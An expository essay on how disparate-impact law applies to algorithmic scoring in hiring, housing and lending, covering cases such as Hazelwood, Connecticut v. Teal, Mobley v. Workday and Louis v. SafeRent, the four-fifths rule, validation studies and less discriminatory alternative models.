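Both measures compare the people selected with a pool of people. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the choice of pool could have decided the case. The federal government accused the district, near St. Louis, of discriminating against Black teachers. The trial court compared the district's teachers with its pupils, few of whom were Black. The appeals court instead used teachers in St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of whom were Black. Hazelwood's teaching staff was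 1.4% Black in 1972–73 and 1.8% Black the next year.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. But it sent the case back because the appeals court had overlooked the district's recent hiring. Title VII had covered public employers only since 1972, and a staff hired mostly before then could look unbalanced even if the district now hired fairly.

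In those two school years, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. The strength of this evidence depended on whether the comparison included the city, which the district wanted to leave out because the city's schools had tried to keep their teaching staff half Black. With the city included, Hazelwood could have expected about 62 Black hires, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without it, the Black share of teachers fell to 5.7% and the expected number to 23, so the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

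*Hazelwood* concerned intentional discrimination, but the *Wards Cove* majority used the same comparison for disparate impact when it rejected a pool of cannery line workers.

Applicants are usually the natural pool for measuring the effect of a test or a scoring model. Justice White (1977), in an opinion covering both *Dothard v. Rawlinson* and *Hazelwood*, complained that the Court had paid too little attention to applicant data. But in *Dothard*, a woman challenged Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards, and women who knew they were too small had little reason to apply. The Court therefore accepted national figures, under which the requirements excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men.

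Changing the comparison pool can reverse the disparity in the hiring example. Group B received 44 of the company's 344 jobs, about 13%, which is below its 17% share of applicants. But if group B makes up only 10% of qualified people in the area, the company would be expected to hire about 34 people from the group, fewer than the 44 it hired. An employer that recruits widely in group B can therefore look worse on applicant figures than one that recruits nobody from it. The Guidelines make an exception when special recruiting has produced an unusual pool.

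### Controlling for other factors

Employers often reply that the groups differ in qualifications. Statisticians usually test this with a regression, which estimates how a decision varies with group membership while holding other factors fixed. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) explains how the choice of factors can distort the estimate in opposite directions.

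Suppose that 750 applicants in group A and 110 in group B have a high school diploma, and the company hires 40% of the graduates in each group and nobody else. That produces the 300 and 44 hires in the example, and a regression that controls for the diploma finds no disparity. But if people can do the job without a diploma, the control hides the effect of the diploma requirement, which is the practice group B wants to challenge. This problem is called included-variable bias. The legal scholar Ian Ayres, whom Jung and colleagues quote, illustrated it with the facts of *Griggs*, where a regression that controlled for education would have made Duke Power look better.

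If the diploma were instead a licence that the job legally requires, the arithmetic would be the same, but an analyst who left the licence out would wrongly conclude that the company treated equally qualified people differently, an error called omitted-variable bias. For example, a lender's records might lack the payment histories that its loan officers saw. If those histories differed by race, a regression could indicate discrimination where there was none.

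Choosing which controls belong in the regression takes legal as well as statistical judgment. Controlling for the diploma in the prima facie case assumes that the job requires one, and may end the case before the employer has to prove that it does. Perhaps the employer should have to justify even the licence requirement, although *Hazelwood* allows the claimant to limit the pool to people with the basic qualifications.

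Some useful predictors are also closely tied to race. Lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would have shown no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

Comparing what happens after the decision doesn't avoid the problem. Black borrowers may repay more often than white borrowers even if the lender didn't demand more of them. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, while Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone above 90% applies the same standard to all, but its Black borrowers will repay more often because each group's repayment rate depends on how far its borrowers are above the cutoff.

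Jung and colleagues propose instead to compare people who have similar risks. They first use all the recorded information, including race, to estimate how likely each person is to have the relevant outcome, such as default on a loan. They then compare the groups' decision rates, controlling only for that estimate, so a diploma can affect the result only as far as it predicts the outcome. Finally, they calculate how much an unrecorded factor would have to matter to change the result.

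They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were about as likely to be carrying a weapon. The disparities were substantially larger than in a standard regression that controlled for everything on record, and they remained when the analysis allowed search policies to vary by location.

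The method works best when a decision has a clear purpose and its success is easy to record. A police search for weapons nearly meets both conditions, although the police learn whether someone is armed only if they search. The method is harder to apply to hiring because an employer sees only the performance of the people it hires, and it may measure that performance by supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate group B, the method will underestimate group B's qualifications and hide part of the disparity.

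### Turning the rule into a definition

Computer scientists adopted the four-fifths rule because they wanted a test they could run on any data set, and the rule was already a formula. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is 80% or less of the majority's. They acknowledged that their definition ignores statistical significance and any pool wider than the data set, and that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity.

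"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" mainly proposes a certificate that would work without access to the employer's model. If nobody can tell from the data which group an applicant belongs to, no model that uses only those data can treat the groups very differently. The paper measures how well someone can guess each person's group with the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. Blind guessing gives 50%.

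If a model selects a share β of the minority and fails the four-fifths rule, it selects at least 1.25β of the majority. Someone could then guess each person's group from the model's decisions, assigning everyone selected to the majority and everyone rejected to the minority. This guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and at most 1 − 1.25β of the majority, so the average of the two error rates is at most 1/2 − β/8.

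In the hiring example, β is 0.22, so the limit is 47.25%. Guessing group membership from the hiring decisions gives an error of 46%, which is below the limit. The certificate uses this reasoning in reverse. If every method of guessing group membership from the data has an average error above 1/2 − β/8, then every model that uses those data and selects at least a share β of the minority passes the rule.

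Data for selective jobs is hard to certify. If a company hires 1% of minority applicants, the limit is 49.875%, so the data must reveal almost nothing about group membership. No one can try every possible method of guessing it, either. Feldman and colleagues tried three kinds of model on their certified data and found no violations, and they note that a better model is a more sensitive detector. Failing the test shows only that some model could do harm, not that the employer's own model does.

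They also suggest that a company might evade detection by interviewing many minority applicants and hiring none of them, which lowers β and weakens the guarantee. This would probably backfire in court. If the company in the example interviewed another 200 people from group B and rejected them all, group B's selection rate would fall to 11% and the ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.37.

Watkins and colleagues object to the whole translation. They argue that a ratio below 0.8 is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. The hiring example supports both points, since 11 hires from 50 fails the rule despite weak evidence of a disparity, and the company with 20,000 applicants passes despite strong evidence. They are also right that the definition changed the rule. The Guidelines compare each group with the group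 that has the highest rate, while the definition always compares the minority with the majority. If a company selects 30% of a minority and 20% of the majority, the Guidelines' ratio is 0.67 and the definition's is 1.5, so only the Guidelines' ratio falls below 0.8.

Some of Watkins and colleagues' criticism is less convincing. They complain that the definition reduces race to two categories, but Feldman and colleagues propose comparing each minority group with the majority separately. They also call the ratio irrelevant to a court's finding. But a court needs to know the size of a gap to judge its practical importance, and in *Griggs* the Supreme Court relied on simple differences in graduation and pass rates. The objection is strongest against the software toolkits they found that have the ratio built in as a measure of fairness, because a developer who sees a score of 0.85 may think that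 a legal question has been settled.

The rule is also losing official support. The Office of Legal Counsel objected that an employer often cannot know whether it has an adverse impact until it counts its results by race, and that the Guidelines therefore bring race into nearly every employment practice. However, an employer can count people by race without making decisions by race, and neither side could test a claim without the counts. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations.

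The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The EEOC's guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring algorithms is already no longer on its website, National Law Review reports. Title VII has never set a numerical threshold.

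## Tying the disparity to an algorithm and to someone responsible

To make a prima facie case under Title VII, a claimant must show that there is a convincing gap in selection rates and that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes it. Showing the cause can be hard even when an employer gives its own written test. When the employer buys a scoring model from another company, the claimant must also decide which part of the system to challenge and which company to sue.

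### Naming the practice

Suppose an employer uses a diploma rule, a written test and an interview, and few Black applicants get through all three. A claimant who shows only the final result has not told the employer what to defend, so the claimant normally needs pass rates for each stage. If the employer proves that the interview did not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the interview.

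The exception in the 1991 Act lets a claimant challenge a whole process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A memorandum by the Act's sponsors said that courts could, for example, analyse the height and weight rules in *Dothard* together, because both were meant to measure strength.

A hiring model may combine hundreds of inputs, from job titles to gaps between jobs, but the most natural view is that the model itself is the employment practice being challenged. It produces one score, as a written test does, and the plaintiffs in *Griggs* didn't have to show which Wonderlic questions kept Black workers out.

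Deleting one input from a model and running it again can give a misleading answer about that input's effect, though an employer might cite this test to argue that engineers can take the model apart. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants from group B live in one postcode and that the same 40 attended the local school. The model rejects anyone with either trait. If engineers delete either input, the model still rejects all 40 because of the other. Each input therefore appears to have no effect, even though together they exclude 40 people. A rule that made the claimant prove the effect of each input separately would protect models with many overlapping inputs, so this is a good case for applying the exception.

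Challenging a single input still makes sense when that input has a large effect of its own. It also makes a less discriminatory alternative easy for the claimant to identify, namely the same model without that input.

The score cutoff can be a separate practice from the model. Suppose 80% of group A and 72% of group B score above 60, while 30% of group A and 22% of group B score above 80. The ratio of selection rates is 0.9 with a cutoff of 60 and 0.73 with a cutoff of 80, so the same model fails the four-fifths rule only at the higher cutoff. The vendor usually builds the model and the employer often chooses the cutoff, so each can blame the other for the result.

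If recruiters see the score but make the decision themselves, the claimant may instead have to challenge the employer's reliance on the score, since a low score harms nobody if every recruiter ignores it. The claimant would need to show that applicants with low scores did worse because of those scores, and not only because recruiters saw the same weaknesses in their applications.

### Why a balanced final result is not a defence

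In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that an employer who corrects a disparity at a later stage of selection is still liable for the screen that caused it. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become permanent welfare supervisors to pass a written exam. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), as did 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white rate. Four Black employees who were already doing the job provisionally sued after failing the exam.

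About a month before trial, the state promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white ones from the list of those who had passed. That was 23% of the Black candidates who had started the process and 13.5% of the white ones. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" ended the case.

The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so the state could not make up for excluding some people with the exam by promoting others in their group. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that disparate impact is a claim about groups. He thought it inconsistent to let claimants prove their case with group figures but bar employers from using group figures in their defense. He also feared that employers would drop tests or hire by quota.

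Powell was right that the majority moved between groups and individuals, but the group figures serve a different purpose at each point. They help show that the exam is an unequal barrier, while the promotion of 11 people who passed it does not show whether the exam was needed to exclude those who failed.

Under *Teal*, an employer cannot defend a model that disproportionately rejects Black applicants by pointing out that its interviewers later favour the Black applicants who remain. If the interviewers do so because of race, the employer also risks a disparate treatment claim. *Teal* applies most clearly to a pass mark or an automatic rejection. Its reach is less certain when software only ranks applicants and a recruiter can still choose someone from the bottom of the list.

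### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, raises all these problems. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers had rejected him every time. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

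Mobley sued only Workday, in February 2023, so he had to show that laws about employers apply to a software vendor. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the court dismissed his complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency". He then added the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* notes that the EEOC filed a brief supporting him. The agency has since stopped pursuing disparate impact claims of its own.

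Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory on 12 July 2024. Title VII and the statutes on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview, whether a person or a program does the work. A spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision. Mobley's allegation that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others was enough to support the agent theory.

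Lin also relied on a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not know, so they would have no discriminatory intent, and if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for covering vendors in intent cases, but it is weaker for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for the effects of a tool it does not understand. The text of the statutes supports Mobley better than the hypothetical does.

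In the same ruling, Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence of intent. Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. Workday objected that its tools vary between employers, but Lin thought rejections across so many industries suggested a common component.

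At this stage Mobley needed only a plausible claim, and his record could not have proved much more. The claimants later cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 8 offers for every 100 applications, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. If each application had an independent 8% chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would get no offers from 100 applications. But the chances are not independent, since a weakness in a person's record affects every application they make. A run of rejections suggests that something about the applicant matters repeatedly, but it doesn't show whether that is race, age, disability or something unrelated to all three.

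#### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed for a much larger group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That phrase applies only if Workday's software scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and the result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

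The definition identifies the practice at issue as Workday's recommendation system as a whole. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports a match as strong, good, fair or low. Lin said that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation, but she left open whether "fair" and "good" scores would too. If "good" counts as a denial, the group will be larger, and many of its members will have received a result that probably helped them.

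Workday argued that employers can turn the tools off, that the tools' effects vary between employers and that many applicants were unqualified. Lin replied that the definition already excludes applicants the software did not assess, and that a single policy can have an unequal effect overall even if it has none at some employers. She added that applicants seeking a court order to stop the practice need to show only that they competed on unequal terms and intend to apply again, not that they would have got the job.

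None of this established that the software disadvantages older people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this step a "low bar". The step's only direct consequence is that the court notifies people that they may join the suit.

#### The 2026 rulings

On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled on a later version of the complaint, which had more claimants and claims. Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age statute, as two federal appeals courts have held. HR Dive reports that Lin again disagreed, but dismissed some of the California claims with permission to correct them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, wrote that the order changed little and that commentators had made too much of it. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately,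 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reject her reading, which would end the age claim regardless of the data.

The corrected California claims survived on 22 June. Workday argued that state law should not cover applicants who live and seek jobs outside California. Lin held that it can, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that allegation. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under state law a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so the claimants do not first have to prove that each customer broke the law. In 2024, Mobley lost a different California claim for aiding discrimination, partly because he had not identified any employer that discriminated.

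Lin also let one claimant argue that the software used signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the claimant had added it without permission, so she did not rule on whether the software disadvantages them.

On 14 September the claimants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three tools now in dispute, using different data, and that for most of those who joined there is no evidence that any of the tools assessed them. It also says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include applicants' ages, and gave no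 opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the age claim has a serious gap.

Workday also pointed out, less persuasively, that the claimants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the tools and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at any employer, so a useful comparison would show whether the gap between older and younger applicants was wider at the employers that used the tools.

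Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far, she has decided that employment statutes can apply to a vendor that acts as an employer's agent, that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute, and that Workday is not an employment agency on the facts alleged. No court has found that Workday acted as an agent or that its software disadvantages any protected group.

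### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, which meant a public agency would pay part of the rent directly to the landlord. The management company turned her down because of her SafeRent Score, which the screening company SafeRent Solutions calculated to predict how risky a tenant would be. In 2022 Louis, another Black voucher holder and a local non-profit sued both companies in *Louis v. SafeRent*.

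The claimants argued that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the money guaranteed by the voucher. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers. The claimants relied on the Fair Housing Act for race and on Massachusetts law for both race and voucher status, which the federal Act does not protect.

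This claim identifies a more specific fault than Mobley's does, but the racial disparity depends on which applicants are compared. Ignoring vouchers harms Black and Hispanic people more when all applicants are counted, because they are more likely to have one. If the comparison includes only voucher holders, the omission affects everyone, so the claimants would need the credit data to explain a racial gap.

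SafeRent argued that landlords, not SafeRent, decide who gets a home, but in July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley allowed the main discrimination claims against it to proceed. The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable because of race and does not limit that ban to landlords, so it could cover a company whose score allegedly determined whether an applicant got a home. Housing law requires claimants to prove that the challenged policy caused the disparity, but Kelley did not expect them to know at the outset how a secret formula weighted each factor.

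The parties settled, so nobody had to prove the claim. In November 2024 Kelley approved a settlement in which SafeRent paid $2.275 million, with about $1.175 million for the affected renters and $1.1 million for their lawyers. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants who use vouchers, unless independent experts had validated the scoring system.

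The change in conduct probably helps renters more than the money does, because it also affects renters who were not paid. But landlords can still obtain an applicant's credit and eviction records and make the same decision themselves. A claimant would then have to challenge the landlord's own policy.

### What vendors and customers are responsible for

| | Workday | SafeRent |
|---|---|---|
| Why the law may cover the vendor | Employers allegedly delegated part of hiring to it | Its score allegedly made homes unavailable |
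| What the claimant must connect to the disparity | The recommendation system | The score, including its use of credit data and neglect of vouchers |
| The vendor's main answer | Customers configure the tools and make the decisions | Landlords make the decisions |
| Position of the customer | Not sued, but could be liable for its own hiring | Management company sued alongside the vendor |
| Outcome | Pending | Settled |

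Claimants have a simpler route under housing law because they do not have to prove that the landlord delegated a function to the vendor. In employment, a vendor can reduce its legal risk by letting customers choose all the criteria, since it then looks more like a maker of spreadsheet software. This may be bad for applicants if the customers know less about the model than the vendor does.

A vendor's customers have little protection from liability in either field. Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, and an employer that relies on a score must still prove business necessity if the score causes a disparity. An employer that buys a model without seeing evidence that it predicts job performance may be unable to prove necessity. The contract might require the vendor to reimburse the employer for losing a lawsuit, but the applicant can still sue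 the employer.

### Getting evidence about a closed system

Mobley's complaint stated a plausible claim by relying on the times of his rejection emails, research on biased algorithms, and Workday's statement that its software could move candidates forward automatically.

To prove their case, claimants need records of each applicant's score, group and outcome, and of the settings the employer used. They can demand documents from the other side in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Their experts may also be able to test the model by changing one detail in an otherwise identical application.

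Mobley's case shows how those demands can fail. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. The claimants wanted Workday's bias tests of its own tools. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

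Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously, as it did in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), while keeping the results from the people suing it. The privilege has a reasonable justification, since companies might test less if every bad result became evidence against them. But because it lets vendors withhold results, a vendor's claim to have tested a model should carry little weight without them.

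Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The contracts let Workday disclose the data under a court order, but she found that this did not give it the legal control the discovery rules require. A year earlier, Lin had expected the same clause to help Workday identify people to notify. When the claimants asked customers directly, some told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution but did not impose one. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

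Even complete applicant files may not record the trait at issue. Lin suggested using graduation years to estimate age, which would work for many people but not for those who studied later in life. California's requirement that employers keep automated-decision records for four years will help only if those records include what an expert needs.

### Why most cases end before trial

Few applicants sue, partly because many do not know that an employer used such software. Those who sue can lose on a legal question before anyone examines the model, as Mobley did in January 2024.

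Whether a case continues often depends on money. Title VII does not allow compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact, so an applicant who wins can mainly get lost pay and an order changing the practice. One person's lost pay may not cover the cost of experts to analyse the model. A class action spreads that cost, but the claimants must first persuade a judge that the same evidence can answer the main questions for everyone. If Lin rejects the classes and breaks up the age collective in *Mobley*, many members will probably find it too expensive to continue alone.

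If the judge certifies the proposed classes, Workday will have a strong reason to settle, even if it expects to win. Workday says the classes include millions of applicants, and a trial could expose its methods and lead to an order that affects more than 11,500 customers. The claimants would have reason to settle too, since they could lose everything if their data do not show causation. SafeRent settled before trial, as Meta did when the federal government challenged its housing advertisements. Such settlements can change a product within months, but they do not produce a ruling on how much evidence is needed to prove that a model caused a disparity.

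## Justifying a model and finding a less discriminatory one

After a claimant shows that a scoring model causes a disparity, the employer can still win by proving business necessity. Employers usually rely on a validation study, which tests whether people with higher scores do the job better. Predictive models tend to do well in such studies, so a case may depend on whether the claimant can find a less discriminatory alternative.

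### How an employer validates a test

The Uniform Guidelines let an employer justify a test by showing that it samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or that it measures a trait, such as honesty, that matters to an important part of the job. The employer can also compare test scores with job performance. A model that infers ability from people's records does not sample the work, so its user must justify it by the trait it measures or by comparing its scores with job performance, as Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015).

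To compare scores with performance, the employer analyses the job to decide what good work means, then picks a measure of it, such as error counts or supervisors' ratings. It collects scores and performance measurements for the same workers and calculates their correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Under the Guidelines, the correlation should generally be strong enough that chance alone would produce it less than once in 20 times.

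That standard becomes easier to meet as the number of workers grows. The correlation must be about 0.2 with 100 workers, but only 0.02 with 10,000. At a correlation of 0.02, scores account for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, proposes that courts instead ask whether a correlation is reasonable evidence and whether the model reflects the essential functions of the job.

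Courts disagree about how strictly to read "necessity". Some ask for a "manifest relationship" between the test and the job, while others look for a significant correlation with important parts of the work. Under either reading, a test can pass without predicting performance very well.

### Why predictive models tend to pass

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that this standard gives little protection against predictive models. A developer builds one by searching records for whatever correlates with the outcome the employer wants, and the employer then defends the model by pointing to that correlation. They concluded that unless someone can show the correlation is spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even if the pattern comes from past prejudice.

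Their testimony gives the example of Evolv, which predicted how long employees would stay and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv left distance out because American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race, but other companies used it. A court might well accept distance as job-related if turnover is expensive, even though it does not measure an applicant's skill. The disparity comes from where people live, so better data would not remove it.

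The argument is weaker when the employer has chosen a poor target. Personnel files don't record who is a "good employee", so the employer has to pick a measurable substitute. A call centre, for instance, could train a model to predict how long workers stay or how many complaints they resolve. If women leave sooner because the shifts clash with childcare, a model that predicts length of stay will reject more women than one that predicts complaints resolved. The employer has to justify its choice of target however accurate the model is, and a judge can examine that choice without understanding the software. Barocas and Selbst add that an employer can change the conditions that affect performance, in this case the shifts.

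Biased labels, the past outcomes a model learns from, are harder to detect. Suppose supervisors rate workers in group B ten points below workers in group A who do equally good work. A model trained on those ratings will learn to score group B lower, and it will look accurate if the employer validates it against the same ratings. The claimant needs a measure that the supervisors did not produce, such as sales, and even that may be misleading if a hostile workplace has made people in group B perform worse.

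*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to Barocas and Selbst written as a fictional court opinion, would require the employer to explain the correlation its hiring model relies on, as well as prove it. The opinion is set in a state populated by animals, where the police department hires with a model that favours carnivores over herbivores. Four officers represent the data.

| Officer | Group | Performance | Model score |
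|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

Scores and performance have a correlation of about 0.45, which would be respectable for a hiring test. But the score only indicates which group an officer belongs to. With the department's cutoff of 120, the model would hire Bert and reject Charles, who performs better than Bert. The fictional court sends the case back so the department can try to explain why the factors in its model lead to good policing.

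That demand goes further than the Guidelines, which accept a correlation with performance without a causal explanation. It would also be very hard to meet for a model with hundreds of inputs. The employer could instead run a more modest check of whether scores predict performance within each group. The model in this example would fail it, because both carnivores have the same score and so do both herbivores.

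Even a valid score does not justify every cutoff. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company that used to hire 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. A model learns those probabilities, and the company then hires everyone whose probability is at least 50%, which means every man and no women. The model's only input is gender. Using it would be disparate treatment at a real company, but a close proxy could have nearly the same effect.

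According to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would create liability only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness," a standard that almost any model with a measurable correlation would meet. The EEOC's planned withdrawal of its part of the Guidelines would not change how other agencies apply them, according to National Law Review.

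### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). One dispute was over the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used this variable until September 2017, according to the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The attorney general alleged that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, affecting both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on whether it needed the variable.

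Earnest could have made a reasonable case for using a college's default rate, since a lender has an interest in repayment and the rate may help predict it. But suppose 12% of borrowers from one college default and 4% from another. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment record would receive different scores because of what other students did. A court would need to know how much the rate improves predictions once the lender has the applicant's own finances. If the rate adds little, the same model without it is an obvious less discriminatory alternative.

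Earnest might have struggled to supply that evidence. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's staff chose variables without firm procedures for deciding whether they would predict default, and that the company never tested its models for disparate impact.

The document also describes a possible case of biased labels. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations and could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The company allegedly designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. A model that copied the underwriters closely would look accurate when tested against their decisions, even if those decisions predicted repayment poorly.

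The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models. Earnest must test its models every year and keep each application's inputs, prediction and outcome. The attorney general relied partly on the federal credit statute, at a time when Regulation B still recognised the effects test, and partly on the state's ban on unfair business practices.

### Equally accurate models with different effects

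If the employer proves necessity, the claimant has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Personnel and credit records contain overlapping clues, so models can reach similar accuracy by relying on different ones. Training also involves arbitrary choices, such as which sample of records to use and which random numbers to start from. These choices can change which applicants score just above the cutoff.

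Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 of the applicants from group A and 30 from group B could do it well.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 55 (45 capable, 10 not) | 45 (40 capable, 5 not) |
| Selected from group B | 20 (15 capable, 5 not) | 30 (20 capable, 10 not) |
| Capable people selected | 60 | 60 |
| Errors | 35 | 35 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.36 | 0.67 |

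Each model selects 75 people, 60 of them capable, and each is 82.5% accurate. The gap in accuracy between the groups is also the same, because both models make 15 errors about group A and 20 about group B. But Model 2 cuts the difference in selection rates from 35 percentage points to 15. It still fails the four-fifths rule, but a less discriminatory alternative only has to reduce the disparity.

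A developer can look for a model like Model 2 by retraining the same kind of model many times, with different samples or random numbers, and comparing the results. A more direct method is to add a penalty for the difference in selection rates to the penalty for errors that training already minimises. Raising the new penalty narrows the difference but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The developer can also remove inputs, as Evolv did with distance.

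### How accuracy limits the disparity

Accuracy and equal selection rates necessarily conflict only when a model is very accurate. In this example, a perfect model would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a difference of 20 percentage points. Each error can narrow that difference by at most one percentage point.

| Accuracy | Errors among 200 applicants | Smallest possible difference in selection rates |
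|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20 points |
| 95% | 10 | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | None |

Model 1 makes 35 errors. An employer therefore could not defend its 35-point difference by arguing that any model this accurate must have one.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, proved a general version of this result. They define a model's utility as the share of capable people it selects minus λ times the share of other people it selects, where λ is the relative cost of a bad selection. Some set of decisions with equal selection rates can match the model's utility if that utility is no higher than

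1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of capable applicants and other applicants. The shares of each group that are capable are b₁ and b₂, and b₁ is the larger. If λ is 1, the limit in the example is 1 − 0.83 × 0.2, or about 0.83. Model 1 selects 75% of the capable applicants and 12.5% of the others, so its utility is only 0.625.

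The result helps claimants less than it may seem to, because it proves only that a suitable list of decisions exists. Writing that list would require knowing in advance which applicants would do well. A real model has only the applicants' records, and perhaps no model built from those records comes close to matching it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the result to reject a blanket defence rather than to prove that a usable alternative is always available.

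They also proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists at the same utility is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty does little to excuse an employer from looking if the law requires only significant improvements, because a developer who knew the whole population could efficiently get as close to the best model as it wanted. Real developers, however, have only a sample of the population.

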